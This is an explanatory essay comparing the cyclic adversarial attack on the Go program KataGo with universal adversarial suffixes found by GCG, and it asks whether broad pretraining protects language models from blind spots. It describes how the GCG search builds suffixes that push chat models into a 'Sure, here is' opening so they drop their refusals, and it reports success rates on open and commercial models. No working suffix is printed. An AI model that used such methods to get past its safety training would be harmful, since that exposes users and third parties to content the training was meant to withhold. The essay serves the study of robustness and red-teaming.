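# Universal adversarial suffixes and whether broad pretraining protects language models from exploitable blind spots

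## The Go attack, the self-play explanation and the claim about broad training

A universal adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually meaningless to a human reader, that makes a chat model comply with many different requests it would normally refuse. The user adds the string to the end of the request. Researchers find these strings by automated search, and the best-known ones come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 search method. Companies train chat models to refuse requests such as those for help making a weapon, and the suffixes showed that users could get around that training.

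The suffixes bear on whether learning from a very large and varied body of text protects a model from exploitable blind spots. A blind spot is a class of inputs on which an otherwise strong system fails badly and repeatably. The clearest known case is in Go, where programs that beat every human professional lose to a simple trick. One explanation is that their training was too narrow, since they learned only from games against copies of themselves. Language models learn from something closer to the whole public internet. If narrow training caused the failure in Go, language models might have avoided this kind of problem, but the suffixes look like evidence that they haven't. How strong that evidence is depends on what went wrong in Go and on what exactly broad training is supposed to do.

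### The ring

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Much of the skill in Go is therefore knowing which groups are safe and which are running out of liberties, and a player who misjudges a large group usually loses.

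KataGo is an open-source Go program, first published in 2019 and stronger than any human. In late 2022, researchers announced that they had trained a second program to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The attacking program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query KataGo's neural network about any board position but had no access to the network's weights. It first found a way to make KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality of the computer scoring rules. The team blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and ran the training again, which produced the cyclic attack.

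The attacker makes a small group of stones inside an area that KataGo dominates. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a closed ring. Meanwhile, the attacker gradually and loosely surrounds the ring from outside, reducing its liberties. A human player of modest ability would notice the danger and respond, for instance by capturing the small group. KataGo plays elsewhere, so the attacker fills the remaining liberties and captures the ring, and KataGo loses a game it was winning easily.

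A Go expert on the team went through one such game move by move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began the encirclement at move 74 and used more than a hundred moves to carry it out. Up to move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves that the expert thought even someone with a few months' experience might find. In games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

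In the comments under a 2023 explainer, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested why such a strong program misjudges rings. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbors. Information has to pass from point to point through dozens of layers to cross the board, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. If the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones, the totals would add up correctly for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, however, a total can travel all the way round, so the network could count the same liberties two or three times and judge the group to be far safer than it is.

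Decent evidence supports at least part of this explanation. Wu reported that opening a gap in the ring removes the error, even if the rest of the tactical situation stays the same. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical boards, one with a complete ring and one without. In one pair, the boards differed by a single stone. The activity was similar until the 26th layer, where a few channels diverged sharply. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation that the type of network makes the wrong count easy to learn and the training data does little to favor the right one. He guessed that large rings in danger appear in fewer than one in a thousand natural games.

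### Visits and win rates

KataGo chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win, and the search uses both to look ahead. On each pass, called a visit, the search follows one promising line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined yet, has the network evaluate that position, and uses the result to update the running averages for the moves along the line. More visits make KataGo stronger because it checks more continuations before it moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman beyond 128 visits per move.

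The attacking program used 600 visits per move and won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at one million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Because 50 games is a small sample, the true rate behind the last figure could be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties, but even at the low end the attacker would win most games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search lowers the attacker's win rate, but no practical amount removes the weakness. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. When given a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

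The attacking program is very bad at Go. It played over 2,300 games against the public on an online server and ended up with a novice's ranking. Beginners beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results make sense only if the attacker is exploiting something specific to KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the strategy without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy to beat KataGo and several other Go programs. People can therefore understand the cyclic attack and explain it to one another, unlike an adversarial suffix, which looks like noise.

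### Three attempts at a defense

Go should be an easy place to fix this kind of problem, because the programs play far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the form of the attack is well known. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tests three defenses.

Wu had already begun the first, a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a system further on attacks that have worked against it. From December 2022 he started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with a ring already under way. After this training, the original attacking program stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker further against the KataGo network of December 2023, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with a variant of the ring. After Wu added positions from the new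 attacks to KataGo's training, the team trained another attacker, which built larger, oblong rings and beat the network of May 2024 in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. (The 65% and the 56% come from different networks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of extra search.) The team also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

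In the second defense, the team alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of KataGo's computing power. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A human player would see all these rings as the same trick with slightly different stones in the middle and would find no variant noticeably harder to defend against than another, but KataGo's training did not carry over smoothly from one to the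 next.

The third defense addressed Wu's suspicion about convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network in which each layer lets every part of the board draw directly on every other part, so the telephone problem should not arise, at least not in the same form. They trained this program from scratch by self-play, and by their estimate it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which loses to beginners and had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

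| Program under attack | Defense | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring positions in training | 65,536 | 27% | Tseng and colleagues |
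| KataGo, May 2024 | more such positions | 4,096 | 75% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | more such positions | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated adversarial training | 4,096 | 59% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | different network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

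The defenses did help. It was easy to protect against any fixed attack, and new attackers generally needed more training to beat the defended programs. The attacker's 78% win rate against the transformer is also weaker evidence than it looks. The transformer had about 560 processor-days of training, compared with more than 40,000 for the KataGo of May 2024, and the attacker's total training, including its earlier work against KataGo, was more than four times the transformer's. Perhaps a transformer with KataGo's training budget would do better, but the results give little reason to expect that it would evaluate rings correctly.

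### Self-play as the remaining suspect

In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a team at DeepMind had independently found a different exploit against a different Go program. They took the two results as strong evidence that the approach both programs share, known as AlphaZero after the DeepMind system that made it famous, is intrinsically vulnerable. But that approach includes self-play, tree search and, in practice, convolutional networks, and the evidence available in 2023 could not show which part was at fault.

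The transformer experiment rules out convolutional networks as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues write that "a likely remaining candidate is the self-play training process". They propose that a faulty method of judging groups can survive millions of games of self-play because the program only meets opponents that are as strong as it is and choose moves the same way. If neither copy tends to build a ring and then attack it, neither loses a game by misjudging one. This is consistent with theory, because although idealized versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, the practical versions carry no such guarantee and may never settle in games with a rock-paper-scissors structure. One of the attack's authors remarked, in the same comment thread as Wu, that some specialists consider the failure of naive self-play textbook material.

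But the argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as its list of possible causes. Elsewhere in the paper, Tseng and colleagues are less definite. They give the remaining candidates as AlphaZero-style training "or deep learning more generally", and allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem. *Beyond the Board*, a companion article by Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), adds the strategic dynamics of Go itself as a possible cause. Testing a Go program of similar strength that learned in some other way, against attackers with the same budget, would settle the question. Neither team built such a program, though they name methods worth trying, such as training against a population of differing opponents.

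The self-play explanation suggests that training on more varied games would have helped, but there is a further reason for caution here, which matters for language models. Large rings in danger are rare in human games as well. By Wu's account, a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years, so a program that had studied every recorded human game would have seen hardly any. More variety would help with rings only if it included them. Scarcity also doesn't fully explain the problem, since the defended versions of KataGo had seen a great many rings and still lost to slightly different ones. Human players judge rings correctly after seeing very few, so their advantage over KataGo doesn't obviously come from more data.

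### How a chat model is made

Language models learn in a way that has little in common with self-play. They process text as tokens, which are often short words and sometimes pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Software splits a text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Given a sequence of these numbers, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and starts again.

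Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model processes an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and other text, and predicts each next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's billions of parameters to reduce the average error. No one labels which statements are true or polite. The model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument because they all help with prediction. KataGo generated all of its own training games, whereas this text comes mostly from a vast number of people writing for their own purposes.

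A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. If asked for the capital of France, it may answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if writing a quiz. Developers turn it into a chat model with further training on a much smaller scale. They train it on sample conversations, then raise the probability of answers that human or automated raters prefer. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Many developers now also train models at length on mathematics and programming, but refusals still come mainly from the later, narrower training, while breadth comes from pretraining. So when a chat model answers a request it should have refused, the fault may lie in the pretraining or in the narrower training.

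An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model go wrong, usually in a way that would not mislead a human. The classic case is a photograph with added static too faint for the eye to notice, which causes a classifier to mislabel it. The attacker works out which direction of change in each pixel pushes the classifier toward the mistake, then changes all the pixels slightly in that direction. Adding a distracting sentence to a paragraph can similarly mislead a system that reads text. An adversarial suffix is also an attack of this kind, in which the attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds tokens that make the model go wrong. The cyclic attack is less similar, because a Go player cannot alter the board at will and has to reach the position through legal moves. In all these cases, an attacker searches for a way to make a particular system fail.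 KataGo had such a weakness despite being very capable at Go, although Gleave and colleagues note that many people had expected these weaknesses to disappear once systems became capable enough.

### What breadth might do

The breadth hypothesis is that training on broad, varied data protects a model from blind spots like those found in Go programs. The reasoning is that self-play leaves whole regions of the game unexplored, whereas text by millions of authors with different aims leaves far fewer gaps. The hypothesis can mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

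The strongest version of the hypothesis says that a model trained on enough variety will have no class of inputs on which it fails badly and repeatably. One counterexample is enough to refute this. If a chat model fails to refuse a harmful request, that may only show that the later, narrower safety training was weak. A clear counterexample would be a broadly pretrained model that reliably fails, on a recognizable class of inputs, at something pretraining was supposed to teach, such as following the plain meaning of a paragraph.

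A more modest version of the claim is that broad training makes blind spots rarer or harder to find. This is a comparison, so no single successful attack can refute it. Testing it requires a measure of how hard blind spots are to find. For Go, Tseng and colleagues use the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins at a chosen rate, which can also be expressed as a share of the computing power used to train the victim. Wang and colleagues' attacker needed about 14% by their estimate. For language models, a good test would take two models of the same size and design, one trained on broad data and one on narrow data, and give the attackers of each the same computing power. If the attackers found as many blind spots in the broadly trained model with the same computing power, the modest version would be false. Newer models may be harder to attack than older ones, but broader training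 may not be the reason. They also tend to be larger and to have had more safety training, and either could explain the difference.

The weakest version of the claim covers only inputs that arise without an attacker. Optimized suffixes are irrelevant to it, since nobody types one by accident. Evidence against it would be ordinary users of a broadly trained model running into severe, repeatable failures about as often as users of a narrowly trained one. This version may well be true, but KataGo, which was trained through self-play, already had nearly this much protection. Professionals and enthusiasts played and studied with it for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring. Falling back on this version therefore gives up the contrast with self-play that made broad training look promising.

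## How a universal suffix is found and what the 2023 experiments showed

How hard it is to find a blind spot depends on the search as well as the model. In 2019, researchers found trigger phrases that worked across many inputs to smaller language models, but until 2023 automated attempts to get past the refusals of chat models mostly failed. People invented the tricks that did work, one at a time. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) then introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They describe it as a fairly straightforward combination of earlier ideas, but against two open chat models it produced single strings that worked on most of the requests they tried, including requests not used in the search.

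### An affirmative opening

An automated search needs a number to improve, and a model's compliance with a request is hard to express as a number. Zou and colleagues therefore searched for a suffix that made the model likely to begin its answer with an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For a harmless request, the opening might be "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup". The search leaves the rest of the answer to the model. A complete answer would have been a worse target, because most requests have many possible answers and the model might almost never give the one chosen. It would also be useless for any other request.

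This relies on the way a model's own earlier words affect what it writes next. In ordinary text, a sentence like "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup" usually comes before a recipe and hardly ever before a refusal. If the suffix gets the model to start that way, the recipe becomes the most probable continuation. Zou and colleagues describe this as switching the model into a kind of "mode", an intuition about its behavior that doesn't explain what changes inside the network.

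The target opening repeats the request because a search for "Sure" alone might find a string that makes the model ignore the request and agree to something else, such as telling a joke. Even the longer opening is an imperfect measure of compliance, since a model can write it and then refuse, or comply in other words. Experimenters therefore grade the model's actual answers after the search.

The quantity that the search tries to reduce, its loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the opening:

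*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(opening | *x*)

Here *x* is the whole input, including the suffix, and *p* is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token of the opening. Pretraining uses the same measure of error, but GCG changes the text instead of the model's parameters.

### Choosing the tokens

Text doesn't allow the tiny adjustments that work on a photograph, because there is nothing halfway between one token and another. There are also too many possible strings to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Even if the attacker changes only one token of the current string, there are about half a million options, and each would need its own run of the model.

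GCG gets around this by estimating the effect of each swap. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and everything it computes after that changes smoothly as those numbers change. GCG can therefore calculate the gradient, which describes how fast the loss would fall if a token were blended very slightly with another. The estimate is often wrong, because a blend isn't a legal input and a complete swap is a much bigger change than the gradient describes, so GCG uses it only to shortlist promising swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of these, measures the true loss for each, keeps the best string and starts again. The method is called "greedy" because it takes the best change it has found at each step, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

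Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, so GCG works directly only on models whose developers have published them. The loss does not reward readable text, and most of the resulting strings look like noise. Zou and colleagues found readable fragments in some, including one that amounts to a garbled instruction to begin with "Sure".

### One string for many requests

The search described so far produces a string for a single request. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues append the same string to many requests, each with its own affirmative opening, and add up the losses. The search then selects the swap that most reduces the total loss.

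Suppose a model refuses to give a recipe for lentil soup or directions for folding a paper crane. With the current suffix, the affirmative opening to each request has a probability of 0.001. The shortlist contains two swaps, A and B.

| String | Soup opening: probability (loss) | Crane opening: probability (loss) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.001 (6.91) | 0.001 (6.91) | 13.82 |
| After swap A | 0.1 (2.30) | 0.001 (6.91) | 9.21 |
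| After swap B | 0.02 (3.91) | 0.02 (3.91) | 7.82 |

A search for the soup recipe alone would select A, but the universal search selects B because it adds the logarithms of the probabilities. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the product is 0.0001 for A and 0.0004 for B. If the search used the average probability instead, it would select A, which averages 0.0505 against 0.02 for B. With logarithms, raising a probability tenfold reduces the loss by 2.30 whether it goes from 0.001 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.1, so a tenfold increase counts as much for a request on which the search has made no progress as for one on which it is doing well.

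The losses can also come from several models at once, which favors strings that work on all of them. In both cases, the search selects only for success on the requests and models it uses, so testing is needed to find out whether the string also works on others.

### Held-out requests

For this test, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, which includes about 500 harmful instructions that they call behaviors. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, even if it got the details wrong. Deciding this sometimes took human judgment. They optimized one suffix on 25 behaviors against one model, then tried it on 100 other behaviors. They did this separately for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on conversations with commercial chatbots, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had put through several rounds of safety training.

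On the 100 held-out behaviors, the suffix for Vicuna succeeded 98% of the time and the suffix for Llama-2 84%. The rates on the 25 behaviors used in the search were 100% and 88%. The rates are close, so the suffixes weren't tied to the exact wording of the 25 requests.

But the held-out requests were not very different from the others. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) removed essentially duplicate requests from AdvBench and counted only 58 distinct behaviors. Many of the 100 held-out requests therefore probably closely resembled one of the 25. The test shows that a suffix carries over to similar requests, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

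The result for Llama-2 is also more informative than the one for Vicuna, because Vicuna's refusals were weak to begin with. When Mazeika and colleagues gave the two models 200 plainly harmful requests with no attack, the release of Vicuna they used complied with 21.5% of them, and Llama-2 complied with none.

Zou and colleagues ran older search methods on the same task. AutoPrompt, from 2020, is nearly identical to GCG but considers swaps at only one position per step. Given the same number of model runs, it matched GCG on Vicuna, but on Llama-2 it succeeded on only 35% of held-out behaviors, compared with 84% for GCG. Two other methods succeeded on 1% or less on Llama-2. Testing with those two methods alone would have suggested that Llama-2 had almost no weakness of this kind. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a model has no blind spots, however broadly it was trained.

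### Trying the suffixes on commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published the weights of their chat models, so Zou and colleagues could not run the search on them. They optimized suffixes on open models and tried them on the commercial ones. Two suffixes came from searches that used two sizes of Vicuna together. A third came from a search that also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. The fourth joined the other three into one long string. The table gives success rates over 388 behaviors.

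| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a plain instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| One long joined suffix | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
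| At least one of the four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The bottom row has the highest rates, but it doesn't describe any one string. It counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes works on it. The three rows above it are the ones that measure how universal a suffix is, and for GPT-4 they range from 24.2% to 34.5%. (The running text of the paper gives different figures in places, including 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.)

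For GPT-4, the suffixes also tended to succeed on the same requests. If the three with separate rates in the table had succeeded independently, at least one of them would have worked on about 65% of the requests, but even with the fourth included, the figure was only 46.9%. Some of this overlap probably comes from the 8% of requests that GPT-4 answered without any attack. The suffixes made refusal less likely, but for just over half of the requests, none of them worked.

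Claude 2 complied with at most eight of the 388 requests, compared with none without a suffix. Zou and colleagues suspected that the rate was low partly because a separate filter screened text before the model processed it. They also warned against reading too much into the high rates for GPT-3.5. Vicuna was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks usually carry over more easily between a model and its copy. Later transfer tests are needed to show how far suffixes carry over between unrelated models.

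The rates for PaLM-2 need another correction, because Zou and colleagues took eight answers to each request from that model and counted a success if any of them complied. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain how much this matters in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a single answer complies with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent answers complies with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 34% when *p* is 5% and *K* is 8. They also sampled 50 highly random answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each of 160 requests, without any attack, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. That figure overstates the danger, because some of the requests are fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Still, an attack that gets many tries should do better than the plain request with the same number of tries. The PaLM-2 suffixes seem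 to do so, since the 0% for the plain request presumably also came from eight answers each.

### Repeating the Llama-2 result

Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2 vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists figures of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% for the 7B model. The 88% matches Zou and colleagues' rate on the 25 behaviors they had optimized on, so the list may mix experiments that measured different things. When Zou and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for each request, they succeeded on only 56% of requests to Llama-2. That is the figure to compare with any later results that also used separate suffixes.

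Mazeika and colleagues ran both kinds of attack under fixed conditions. The table compares Zou and colleagues' results with theirs on the 200 requests that most resemble AdvBench.

| Model | Measured by | No attack | One suffix for many requests | A separate suffix for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Zou and colleagues | not given | 98% | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B | Mazeika and colleagues | 21.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
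| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Zou and colleagues | not given | 84% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mazeika and colleagues | 0% | 20.0% | 34.5% |

The Vicuna result roughly holds up. For Llama-2, the rate for a single suffix falls from 84% to 20%, and the shared suffix now does worse than the separate ones instead of better. Llama-2 refused every one of these requests without a suffix, so 20% is still a real effect. It shows that a single string can undo refusals across many requests, but it would not be safe to say that such a string works on most requests to Llama-2.

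Part of the disagreement comes from grading. Early studies often counted an answer as a success if a program found no stock refusal phrases in it. Mazeika and colleagues found that with this method, the length of answer experimenters allow can change the success rate by up to 30%. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated graders to the same answers from models under a GCG attack. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer Meta model, the success rate was 1.9% with one grader and 7.7% with another. The grader with the lower rate missed many fake news stories and fake reviews that the human annotator had counted as harmful. The other flagged refusals as harmful, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

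Grading errors alone cannot explain the gap for Llama-2, however. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the rate that a grader reports and the true rate. If the true success rate is *α*, and the grader accepts a share *t* of real successes and a share *f* of failures, the expected reported rate is

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

If the true rate were 20%, a grader that accepted every real success would also have to accept 80% of the failures for the measured rate to reach 84%. No reasonable grader is that bad, and Zou and colleagues used some human judgment. Grading errors matter much more when attacks rarely work. If the true rate is 4% and the grader accepts 90% of successes and 3% of failures, the measured rate is about 6.5%, and almost half of the counted successes are mistakes.

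The search probably accounts for more of the gap. GCG tests random swaps, so two runs on the same model produce different strings, and on a model that refuses firmly, one run may find a good string while another gets stuck. The amount of computation also matters. Wan and colleagues ran GCG with less computation on Llama-2-7B-Chat and, by their annotator's count, succeeded on only 4.2% of 520 AdvBench requests, far below the lowest figure in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's list.

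## The view that suffixes count against protection by breadth

Even at the lower success rates, single strings undid refusals across many requests in models trained on an enormous variety of text. The most direct reading is that breadth failed to protect them. On this view, suffixes work against language models roughly as rings work against KataGo, and both show that a system can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs chosen to defeat it.

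### From Go programs to language models

FAR.AI, the nonprofit research group behind the 2024 attempts to defend KataGo, made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a few months before GCG appeared. It said people working on AI safety had often assumed that adversarial robustness, or reliability against deliberate attempts to make a system fail, would be "solved naturally as machine learning (ML) systems grow more capable and general". KataGo plays Go far better than any human but still loses to the cyclic attack, so capability alone doesn't bring robustness. Language models were the most general systems available, and they failed too. FAR.AI cited a 2022 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which language models remained exploitable after considerable adversarial training. Its best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit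 any current machine learning system that did something non-trivial.

The suffixes fit this guess, though it wasn't a bold prediction, since people had already been tricking chat models by hand. Still, an automated search that produces one string for many requests resembles the Go attack much more than a hand-written trick does.

Only the language models bear directly on breadth, however, because the breadth hypothesis already predicts that narrowly trained Go programs like KataGo will fail. Go still matters to the argument because KataGo kept its blind spot long after it had passed the best humans. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu says that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". This counters the reply that the language models of 2023 failed because they weren't very good yet, and that the problem would go away as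 they improved.

FAR.AI acknowledged that this leaves a gap, because a system that is both capable and general might still be robust. KataGo has only the first property, and the language models of 2023 were general but not especially capable.

FAR.AI doubted this mainly because robustness seems to reduce accuracy. One defense for image classifiers, DensePure, can guarantee correct answers when an attacker changes a picture very slightly. On a standard test it did so for 77.8% of pictures, while the best undefended classifier at the time got 91.0% right on unaltered ones. With changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see, DensePure's figure fell to 54.6%. If robustness reduces accuracy this much, the most capable systems at any time may be among the more vulnerable, because their developers haven't sacrificed accuracy for it. Discussing their own results, Zou and colleagues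 noted that developers of vision systems almost never use the best defenses, partly because of the lost accuracy, and that the same might happen with language models.

But a trade-off of this kind can't explain KataGo's weakness. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no such trade-off, since the aim of the game is to beat an opponent who is trying to beat you. If rings and suffixes have a common cause, it must be something else.

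Adam Gleave, who led the Go project, wrote in an online discussion in 2023 that it had made him expect robustness to improve less with scale. He had already known of experiments in which more pretraining data made image classifiers harder to fool, and FAR.AI accepts that result too. The result is evidence for the modest version of the breadth hypothesis, and it comes from people who argue against the hypothesis overall. Gleave changed his mind about scale, and KataGo's failure is a reason to expect less from more training, but it gives little reason to expect less from making training more varied.

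By July 2024, Gleave was applying the lesson to chatbots. He told Scientific American that if researchers couldn't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there was "little prospect of patching similar issues like jailbreaks in ChatGPT" in the near term. (A jailbreak is any input that gets a chat model past its refusals, whether a person or a program wrote it.) His argument holds only if Go is the easier case, which it probably is, and the two problems are of the same kind.

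This view does not imply that blind spots are permanent. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. These estimates were subjective, and FAR.AI counted the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet that standard and still have many less serious blind spots.

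### Whether the ring is only a curiosity

One participant in the 2023 discussion thought the Go result was a curiosity at best, because the attack exploited a weakness of one type of neural network, the cause was probably known, and new training would almost certainly remove it. Wu pointed out in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings are rare in natural games. This makes the participant's view look reasonable, since KataGo may just have needed to train on more of them. If the flaw is specific to KataGo in this way, it is a poor guide to language models.

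Another participant answered that fixing one vulnerability is no evidence that it was the last. Few people have any reason to look for others in Go, so years could pass before anyone found one. The participant asked whether the objector would bet at a thousand to one that fifty researcher-years of work would turn up nothing new, and also asked people who expect training to solve the problem to make predictions in advance. In 2015, many of them would have predicted that such exploits work on image classifiers but not on a vastly superhuman Go program. The objector then limited the claim to the ring itself.

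Even that limited claim has held up poorly, because retrained attackers still won with rings against programs that had practiced on rings and against a different type of network. The gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, was the kind of new vulnerability the reply had predicted, and a small team found it with less than fifty researcher-years of work. The ring is therefore more than a curiosity, but we don't know whether a more broadly trained program would have had the flaw.

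A third participant suggested that size, rather than breadth, could explain any difference in robustness between Go programs and language models. Some theoretical work implies that a network needs far more parameters to be robust than to be accurate. Go networks have roughly 0.1 billion parameters, and by a rough estimate they might need a thousand times as many to be robust. That estimate assumes that Go is about as hard as classifying photographs, so it is little more than a guess.

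### Comparing the two attacks

The view depends on the two attacks being alike in the ways that matter.

| | Cyclic attack on KataGo | Universal suffix |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers found it | By training a program against KataGo | By searching over tokens with GCG |
| Access needed | Answers from the network on any position, but not its weights | The weights of at least one model |
| Success on systems outside the search | 6% of games against Leela Zero, 4% against ELF OpenGo | 0% to 80% of requests, depending on the string and the commercial model |
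| Would a human make the mistake? | No, even a fairly weak player would see the danger | Probably not |
| Can a human carry it out? | Yes, and adapt it during play | Anyone can paste the string, but nobody knows how to adapt it by hand |
| Is there a clear right answer? | Yes, the rules decide who wins | Only given a policy on what to refuse |
| What patching did | Stopped the known attack, but not retrained attackers | Made attacks more expensive in tests on small models |

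The suffix does resemble the ring in several rows, particularly in its universality. One string combined with hundreds of different requests is a class of inputs, whereas a string that worked on only one request would be more like a single lost game.

Transfer also has a parallel in Go. Wang and colleagues found that their attacking program could beat other superhuman programs without training against them. Its win rates of 4% and 6% are low, but the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of such games. An experienced player who watched the attacker thought it did poorly on other programs because it had memorized how KataGo tends to respond. Human players who use the ring understand the trick, so they can leave their opponents fewer ways to escape, which should work better against a program they haven't practiced on. No one understands a typical suffix that well, so the only way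 to get a new one is to search again.

The difference in access makes it hard to compare how much work the two attacks take. In the Go work, the team blocked the trick that made KataGo pass too early, then doubted that the attacker could beat the improved program and considered canceling the training run. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the attacker's win rate jumped. If finding a suffix takes much less work than this, the reason may be that GCG has access to the model's weights, not that language models have more blind spots than Go programs.

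The human comparison also shows only that these systems differ from people in what fools them, not that people learned in a way that leaves no blind spots. Tseng and colleagues call a Go program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. KataGo clearly fails this standard. A chat model seems to fail an equivalent one, since a person who had decided not to answer a question would hardly change their mind because of gibberish at the end. But researchers optimized the ring against KataGo and the suffix against language models, and nobody has been able to run a search like that on a person. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* allows that people may have blind spots of their own that are harder to find, because experiments on humans are expensive and no one can read the brain's wiring.

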